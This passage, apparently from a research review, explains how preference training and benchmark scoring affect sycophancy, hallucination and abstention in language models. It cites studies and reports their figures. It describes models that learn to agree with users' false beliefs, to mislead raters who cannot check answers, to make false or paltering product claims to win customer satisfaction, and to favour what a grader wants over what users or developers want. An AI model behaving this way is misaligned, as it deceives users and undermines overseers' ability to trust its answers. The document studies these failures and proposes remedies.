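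| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 90% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 17% |

A modest preference for agreement can therefore produce a model that nearly always agrees. The effect is much smaller if the model rarely agreed at the start, so a model that assigns a high probability to a fact whatever the user believes is partly protected.

The score gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues prove that a reward model that fits the raters' choices exactly scores agreeing answers higher on average when the average log-odds of raters preferring them are above zero. Raters can prefer agreement most of the time without meeting this condition. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is dangerously wrong. The log-odds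 are 0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth, for an average of −0.09, so the reward slightly favours correction. Strong optimisation can still increase agreement, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the average.

Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as happens when a chatbot asks its users for ratings.

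They tested how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. For each question with a wrong suggestion from the user, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the prompts where it had the higher average score, and less common on the others.

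So on most of these prompts the reward favoured the truth, and ratings have removed many common misconceptions from models' answers. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. When raters know that a broken mirror does not bring bad luck, or look it up, they prefer the correct answer. When they are wrong or can't check, their ratings can reward a false one.

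Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement. It subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief:

penalty = max(0, (1/β) × log(A/C))

where A is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers and C is its average over correcting ones. In the table's example the penalty is exactly one point, which returns agreement to 30%. It goes no lower, since the correction only prevents an increase. Using it requires knowing during training which users' beliefs are false and reliably detecting agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief by selective framing. The researchers have not trained a model with this correction. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty did reduce sycophancy when a system chose the best of several answers.

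### When raters cannot check the answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues studied RLHF on tasks that are hard for raters to check. Raters had a few minutes to judge either answers to questions about long passages or computer programs. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted as right rose by 24.1 percentage points for the passages and 18.3 for the programs.

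In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated a shop where the customer has almost no way to check the assistant's claims, because the customer can see only the prices of three products. The researchers varied whether the assistant knew that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, knew that it lacked the feature, or had no information about it. They compared Llama-3-8B with a version trained by RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often each version told the customer that the product had the feature.

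| What the assistant was told | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained assistant recommended products better when the truth was favorable, but made false or unsupported claims in most other cases. More than 80% of its responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%.

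To find out whether the model had lost track of the facts, the researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and treated its probabilities as its beliefs. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index near 0 means the model's claims closely match its beliefs or consistently contradict them, as a liar's would, and an index near 1 means the two are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The model seems to have become less honest without becoming much less informed, although post-training can distort the probabilities used here as a proxy for belief. This is close to the indifference to truth that Hicks, Humphries and Slater attribute to all such systems, except that it grew during training.

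Liang and colleagues also estimated how much different kinds of misleading language harmed customers' decisions. After RLHF, the most harmful kind was paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. A fact-checker that looks at one sentence at a time would miss this. The estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 points on the study's measure of how good the purchase was for the customer, while the harm from unverified claims barely changed.

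The shop is an extreme case. The models are small, they are rewarded for pleasing the customer immediately, and the customer can't return the goods before rating. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, paltering and unverified claims rose by about 8 and 9 percentage points, compared with 58 and 56 in the shop.

Training can also make a model more inclined to please whoever grades it. Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted.

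### Where agreement with users begins

Researchers often blame preference training for sycophancy, but only a few have tested the earlier stages of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each training stage of three small models whose developers have released the intermediate versions. They counted how often a model agreed with the user's stated opinion, flattered the user in personal advice, and dropped a correct answer when the user argued against it.

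| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
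| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters in advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Supervised fine-tuning had a much larger effect on flattery and shared opinions. OLMo 3 had the biggest late increase, from 81.8% to 93.5%, during a further stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

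The high rates at which base models drop correct answers should be treated with some caution, because a base model may change its answer even when the user hasn't disagreed. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, controlled for this by giving each model a short moral story with a verdict already filled in as its own answer, then having the user disagree, challenge the verdict or make a neutral remark. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo 3 7B dropped the verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark.

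Even after subtracting such changes, Huang and Cai found sycophancy before post-training in most of the 30 model histories they followed. In OLMo 3 7B, the extra changes caused by a disagreeing user rose from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after instruction-style text was added to the training mix, while the model was still training on next-token prediction. In Apertus 8B, they stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. Post-training as a whole raised the figure in some models and lowered it in others, typically by about 11 points.

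*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that base models already defer to a claim in the prompt, but that models start dropping an answer because the user objects only after post-training.

#### Sycophancy from harmless-looking pairs

Preference training can still make a model much more sycophantic. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly at first. When the user objected, it switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 percentage points in the same model. Their users argued harder, in up to four rounds that ended with citations, and the model already gave in 60.5% of the time before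 preference training. The milder objections in the first study may have left more room for an increase.

OLMo 3's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. If q₀ is the model before this training and q the model being trained, DPO increases the margin

log [q(chosen) / q₀(chosen)] − log [q(rejected) / q₀(rejected)]

so the model learns from whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones. In about half of OLMo 3's pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The aim was to teach quality. But the larger Qwen also gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the smaller one.

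Blank and colleagues found nothing in the pairs themselves that would teach a model to give in. Only 4% contained more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs, and those corrections were usually requests for something the model had left out. Yet when the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the pairs from the two Qwen models, the trained model gave in 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% with the original labels. Across 15 pairs of source models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' rates of giving in explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

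Swapping the labels is not a usable remedy because it trains the model towards the answers of a far weaker model. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspicious pairs also had little effect, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a similar result after removing 30,000. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, whereas six other methods that learn from contrasts increased it at least as much as DPO. Testing the models that write the answers for sycophancy before using them is more practical. Tülu 3's original pairs drew on a wide pool of models, and its sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When the answers came from the two Qwen models instead, sycophancy more than doubled.

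A developer can't rely on tests of a related model. Huang and Cai tried to predict which stories would make the final Tülu 3 8B model change its verdict under pressure, after accounting for those where it changed without pressure. Tests of the version of the same model saved after preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while tests of a sister model with the same base but different post-training removed only 19%.

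### Ranking answers by accuracy

Preference training can also use rankings based on accuracy instead of approval. Katherine Tian and colleagues did this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They built the pairs as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, such as a short biography.
2. A second model splits each answer into individual claims.
3. Each claim receives a score, either for whether a Wikipedia article supports it or for how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked about it repeatedly.
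4. The answer with the higher average score becomes the chosen one in each pair.

They then trained the 7-billion-parameter model with DPO. Its factual error rate was 58% lower than that of Llama-2-chat of the same size in biographies, and 40% lower in answers to medical questions.

Both answers in a pair come from the same model, which avoids the problem with the two Qwen models, although accurate answers may still differ from inaccurate ones in length or tone. Checking claims against Wikipedia rewards truth to the extent that Wikipedia is accurate and complete. Checking them for consistency needs no reference text, but it rewards the claims in which the model has the most confidence. This makes the model more honest, but a popular misconception can still get a perfect score.

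An average score per claim also rewards leaving things out. Suppose one biography contains 20 claims, 17 of them right, and another contains 5 claims, all right. The second scores higher, 100% to 85%, though it contains 12 fewer true claims. Subtracting the number of wrong claims from the number of right ones would put the first ahead, 14 to 5, but subtracting more than four points for each wrong claim would put the second ahead again. The developer has to decide how bad an error is compared with an omission, because this can't be determined from the data.

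*FLAME* (2024), by Sheng-Chieh Lin and colleagues, studied the same conflict in a general assistant and found that both stages of ordinary post-training made answers less factual. In fine-tuning, the human-written answers contained facts the model lacked. In the reward stage, rewards for helpfulness favoured longer, more detailed answers, which a model can only produce by guessing once it runs out of facts. For requests that call for facts, the researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on its own answers instead of people's. They then used separate preference pairs for factual accuracy and for general quality. The resulting model was more factual than one with standard training and followed instructions about as well.

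In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained a reasoning model with a reward that combined accuracy, level of detail and relevance. On six tests of long answers, the model's hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, while detail rose by 23%.

The same problem is more severe for refusals. "I can't help with that" contains no false claims. If the scoring counts it as perfectly accurate, the best-scoring model refuses everything, and if it counts as worthless, the model should always guess. Rewards that score abstention separately give it a value in between.

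Checking each claim also doesn't catch paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, as a sales pitch can. To prevent it, a developer has to judge what a reader would conclude from the whole answer.

### Invented references and flattery in current models

Much of the evidence above comes from small or old models, and newer ones may not have the same faults. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if the trend across models showed a fifth or less of the original effect remaining by the end of that period. Of the 50 findings, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

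One expired finding was that models often invent references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited with GPT-3.5 did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent a reference, though some other current models still do. Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate for the leading models as at or approaching zero. Models still hallucinate about niche subjects and invent names of software packages, but less than before. Because the study compares models by release date, it can't show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning rather than from larger models or other changes.

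The results on sycophancy are more mixed than some headlines suggest. The Russian news report *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026) lists agreeing with users among the faults that have grown. In the study itself, six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had expired, including the finding that models abandon correct answers when challenged. The one that had strengthened was that models' praise follows the user's preference. For example, a model rates a piece of writing more highly because the user says they like it.

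One possible reason for the split is that a developer can easily use an answer key to detect when a model gives up a correct answer, but there is no key for how good a poem is. A rater who likes hearing praise will reward it, and a reward for factual accuracy does not measure whether the praise is deserved.

Developers can reduce flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it praised almost any idea, including harmful ones. As Gubailovsky recounts, the company admitted relying too much on users' immediate ratings. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, but still found substantial levels of harmful behaviour in updated models.

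### What the best-scoring model would say

Under supervised fine-tuning, the best-scoring model answers as the writers did. It is truthful when the writers were right and it has the facts; otherwise, it produces answers that resemble theirs. Under human ratings, the best-scoring model gives whatever answer raters approve of most. That answer is true if raters can recognise the truth, but in Liang and colleagues' shop it was usually a false assurance. Ranking by checked claims comes closer to rewarding truth, because the best-scoring model makes only claims that the reference text supports. However, it may make very few claims, and they may still mislead.

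Training a model to abstain on unfamiliar questions should carry over to a new subject if the model can tell that it lacks the answer there, which Kadavath and colleagues' models could not always do. Preference training can also carry over in unwanted ways. In the OLMo 3 results, a model trained on pairs that almost never contained an objection still learned to give in to objections. Tests after preference training should therefore include behaviour that doesn't appear in the pairs.

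Unlike Prasad and colleagues' inserted corrections, fine-tuning needs no extra system when people use the model. But it adds few facts, and the gains last only until the next round of training. The chatbot audit tested the same model service twice, two months apart, and found that the service's behaviour had reversed.

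## Penalties for wrong guesses and credit for abstaining

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is always the better strategy under this binary scoring. If one of a finite number of plausible answers is right, at least one of them has some chance of being right, so giving that answer scores more than zero on average, while abstaining always scores zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point.

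Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. On a test that counts only correct answers, the second scores 64 and the first scores 60, although the second gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none. If one new test penalised errors, guessing would still raise scores on all the others, which is why OpenAI's 2025 preprint argues for changing how the main existing tests are scored.

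Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests from popular leaderboards. Only WildBench, in which models grade answers to real users' requests on a 10-point scale, gave any credit for abstaining. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for an answer that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors or hallucinations. So even on WildBench, "I don't know" may well score below a false answer. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so the scoring can shape a model even if nobody trains it on the tests.

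Reinforcement learning with a binary reward can directly train a model to stop abstaining. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used such a reward to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small chat model, on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The model abstained on 6% of the test questions before training, but abstention fell to zero early in training. Accuracy, the usual measure of success, rose from 38.7% to 56.3%, but the model now gave a false answer to every question it didn't get right.

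### How a penalty sets the threshold

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − L(1 − p)

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). This fraction is the confidence threshold: the best strategy is to answer above it and abstain below it.

| Penalty L | Threshold | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score when 80% sure |
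|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(OpenAI's preprint misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold, which is 3.)

Giving credit for abstaining has the same effect as penalising errors. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and then dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3, which penalises errors and keeps the same 75% threshold. Kalai and colleagues use the credit version in their main experiment because people find its incentives easier to understand.

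The formula doesn't set the penalty, which should depend on how much harm a wrong answer could do. An invented load limit for a lift could kill someone, so it should carry a larger penalty than an invented meaning for an acronym, which usually does little harm. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero fits that ranking, so the guidelines don't determine the threshold.

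### SimpleQA with a penalty

OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but had an error rate of 75%, compared with 26%. A small penalty for wrong answers would therefore reverse their ranking. The table gives each model's score per 100 questions.

| Penalty L | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Abstaining every time |
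|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9 | −13.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

With any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher than the other model. At a penalty of 1 point, both models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. At that penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it answered, just short of the 50% it needed to break even.

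This rescoring is a little unfair to both models because their instructions didn't mention a penalty. Students leave more questions blank when they know that wrong answers lose marks, and a model might also abstain more often if its instructions stated the penalty.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which add the scoring rule to each question, for example that abstaining earns 75% credit. In a closed rubric, the question leaves the rule out.

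They first reran the comparison on SimpleQA. With a closed rubric, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and abstained on 2.6%. They then added a sentence telling the model to make its best guess because only right answers earned credit. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had scored lower under the closed rubric because it abstained more, not because it could answer fewer questions correctly.

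The same figures suggest that GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong. It was correct on about 43% of the questions it originally chose to answer. Answering nearly all the rest raised its attempts by 61.7 percentage points but its correct answers by only 5.8, a success rate of about 9% on the additional questions.

The main experiment asked whether a developer would have a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of the time and tested a simple consistency check:

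1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. If not, it abstains.

The table shows average scores without the check and then with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
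| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The score at L = 0 is accuracy, and accuracy minus the score at L = 1 is the error rate. Under the closed rubric, the check cut GPT-5's error rate from 44% to 14% and Gemini's from 28% to 9%. It also lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer trying to top a leaderboard based on accuracy would leave it out. Under the open rubric, the check raised every score.

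At L = 0, where the rubric said never to abstain, the researchers replaced the consistency check with a step that picked the better of the two answers. The improvement there shows that a system told the rule can use its second answer in whichever way the rule rewards, not that a system can abstain without lowering its score.

The check is also worthwhile when the penalty isn't stated, as the second column shows. Under the closed rubric, the check lowers Gemini's accuracy by 10 points and its error rate by 19 points, so it improves Gemini's score at any penalty above about 0.53. The threshold is even lower for the other three models. Stating the rule has a separate benefit, because the models adjust to it. Without any check, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score at L = 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22.

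In nearly every case, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough at higher penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering. Since the models had been told the scoring rule, this is good evidence of overconfidence. The check requires three model calls per question and, like any test of consistency, misses popular misconceptions.

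Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics better reflect real use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could score well on every open rubric and still guess freely when a user states no threshold. A developer should therefore choose a default threshold for such questions and also test the model without a stated rule, using the penalty that matches the default. Kalai and colleagues also note that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess 1987".

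### Training with a penalty

A developer can also put the penalty into the training reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to L = 1. They used a common reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

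advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. Under a binary reward, both get the same score, so both have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With the three-valued reward, the average reward is −0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1. If the group instead contains one abstention and one right answer, the abstention has the negative advantage. Over many questions, the model should learn to abstain where it tends to be wrong and answer where it tends to be right.

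The researchers trained the models on questions from one test, CRAG, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets of factual questions. The table shows average results for Llama-3.1-8B when it had no documents to consult.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" for unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
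| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| +1, 0, −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The three-valued reward cut errors by more than half and lowered accuracy by about one point. Fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels made the model abstain nearly as often but lowered accuracy by 12 points, so that model was much worse at choosing when to abstain. One likely reason is that the labels were fixed before training, while the reward depends on what the model can answer at each training step.

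When the model could consult documents, the new reward did better still on CRAG. Errors fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. On the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the new reward abstained on 84.5% and got the other 15.5% wrong. The model trained with a binary reward got nearly all of them wrong.

Some of the gain came from better answers. On questions that name the options, such as which of two things is larger, the error rate fell from 39.8% to 16.5% while abstention rose by only about 4 points, so most of the drop in errors came from additional correct answers.

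#### The choice of reward for abstaining

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining. Rescaling each set of rewards so that abstaining earns zero gives the equivalent penalty for a wrong guess and the equivalent threshold. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent L | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
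| −0.5 | 1/3 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Abstention rose with the threshold, as the formula predicts. The researchers conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they scored the models by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which is the score that a reward of 0 trains for. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 3.1 per 100 questions and the one trained with 0 scores −1.6. The result therefore doesn't support a reward of 0 as a general recommendation, for example for developers building a medical assistant.

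### When a model learns to abstain on everything

With the same three rewards, Gao and colleagues found that training often made models abstain far too much, and sometimes on every question. This is a failure of the training process, since answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model is more than 50% sure. A model that always abstains scores zero, which is less than it would score by answering the questions it knows.

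The cause is how the algorithm compares answers. Early in training, the most common kind of group that affects how often the model abstains contains only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose that of eight attempts at a question, six are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Because the group has no right answer to earn a higher reward, the update favors only abstaining.

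Lowering the reward for abstaining does not solve this. If abstaining earned −0.9 instead of 0, its advantage in this group would still be +1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards. The size matters only in groups that contain all three outcomes, so the threshold of a model trained with GRPO need not match the formula exactly.

The habit of abstaining probably spreads easily because the words "I don't know" are the same for every question, whereas the model has to learn each right answer separately. Once the model abstains on every attempt, all rewards in a group are equal, so every advantage is zero, learning stops, and the model can't recover by itself.

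#### Warning signs

The collapse shows up early in the training records, as abstention climbs quickly and accuracy falls. A developer who tracks only the error rate will see what looks like rapid progress. The share of groups with only wrong answers and abstentions gives an even earlier warning, because it can be measured before training starts. If the share of groups in which every attempt is an abstention grows during training, the model is running out of examples to learn from. The developer should then go back to an earlier saved version, since further training won't help.

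The number of questions in each training step also matters. With 64 questions per step, Llama-3.1-8B soon abstained on every question. With 128 or 256, accuracy still dropped noticeably at the start, but the collapse was less severe.

#### What prevents it

Gao and colleagues' method, KARL, changes the reward according to whether the model got the question right at least once in the group:

| Group of attempts | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
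|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is right | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| None is right | does not occur | +1 | −1 |

In the first of two training stages, half the questions use the new reward and the other half use a binary one. The binary reward gives zero for both wrong answers and abstentions, so groups of responses that contain only these have no effect on training. The model can therefore learn to give more right answers before it is strongly pushed to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the new reward, and the remaining errors tend to become abstentions.

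Both halves of the first stage are necessary. When the researchers used only the new reward from the start, final accuracy was 36.0%, compared with 42.7% for the full method. When they used only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again in the second stage, because there were no abstentions left to reward. A model can get stuck at either extreme, so developers have to make sure that both answers and abstentions keep appearing during training.

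The next table compares the methods on Natural Questions, again with Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns give the score per 100 questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Fixed +1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

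KARL gave more right answers than the fixed reward did, but also more wrong ones, so it scores higher only for penalties up to 1.5. With a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed reward led to abstention on 83% of questions but still beat KARL by 6.8 to 2.1 at a penalty of L = 1. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first in both cases, using a reliability score that deducts more for heavy abstention. The case for KARL is stronger on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that it wasn't trained on. There, Llama-3.1-8B got 57.7% right and 9.5% wrong with KARL, compared with 39.0% and 4.0% under the fixed reward, so KARL scores higher at any penalty below 3.4.

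KARL's reward also gives the full +1 to every attempt at a question when all of them are abstentions, because none of them is right. A model that abstained on everything would therefore earn the highest possible reward, more than the 0.8 that a model earns by always answering and being right 90% of the time. GRPO compares attempts only within a group, so it doesn't push the model directly toward this solution, and the first stage makes it less likely by producing a model that answers readily before the second stage begins. Since the reward itself doesn't prevent the collapse, avoiding it depends on the order of training. Anyone who lengthens the second stage or changes the algorithm should check for the warning signs again.

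### A public test that penalises errors

AA-Omniscience is one of the few widely followed tests on which guessing can lower a model's score. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) drew 6,000 questions on 42 topics from academic and industry sources. The researchers' employer, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, now runs a version with 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and all those it had published, then corrected others and added new ones. Models answer without web search, because allowing it would test something different.

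The net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ranges from −100 to 100. When the company launched the test, it explained that it chose to penalise errors here in particular because a made-up fact is not useful, whereas a failed attempt at writing code still can be.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

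wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

so the rate leaves out all the questions that the model got right. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The error rate, by contrast, is a share of all the questions. Suppose that two models each answer 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
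| Well informed, always guesses | 90 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 100% |
| Poorly informed, cautious | 10 | 18 | 72 | 18% | 20% |

The first model gives fewer false answers but has five times the hallucination rate. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model has 60 right answers, 8 wrong answers and 32 abstentions, its rate is 20%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it had abstained on, the rate rises to 27%, even though it makes no new errors. A model that never answers has a rate of zero.

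On the current version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

We can use these figures to estimate how the leaders differ. If Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% right and has a net score of 46, it must get about 22% wrong. Solving the two equations for Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 59% right and 5% wrong.

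| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. It scores higher overall only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. For a user who will check every answer, Claude Fable 5.1 may be the better choice.

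The questions are deliberately difficult, so neither error rate predicts how often these models are wrong in ordinary use.

### Whether scoring has changed models

Scores on this test have improved a great deal. When Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and even the best had net scores only slightly above zero. The top score is now 54, on a version that is harder for most models. In the launch report, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26% or 28% (the report gives both). In a later Artificial Analysis snapshot of the original test, Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, at 17%.

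This is weaker evidence for the effect of scoring than it looks. The versions are not directly comparable, and a different model has the lowest rate each time. Newer models have also learned more facts, which raises the net score without any change in how they handle uncertainty. No experiment has compared models whose developers used different scoring rules, so the rules' contribution is unknown.

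Some developers and evaluators seem to have responded. Kalai and colleagues cite a document about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that reports a net score with a penalty of 1. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its main Intelligence Index, which ranks models on nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and the share of failures without a hallucination (1 minus the hallucination rate) counts for 5%.

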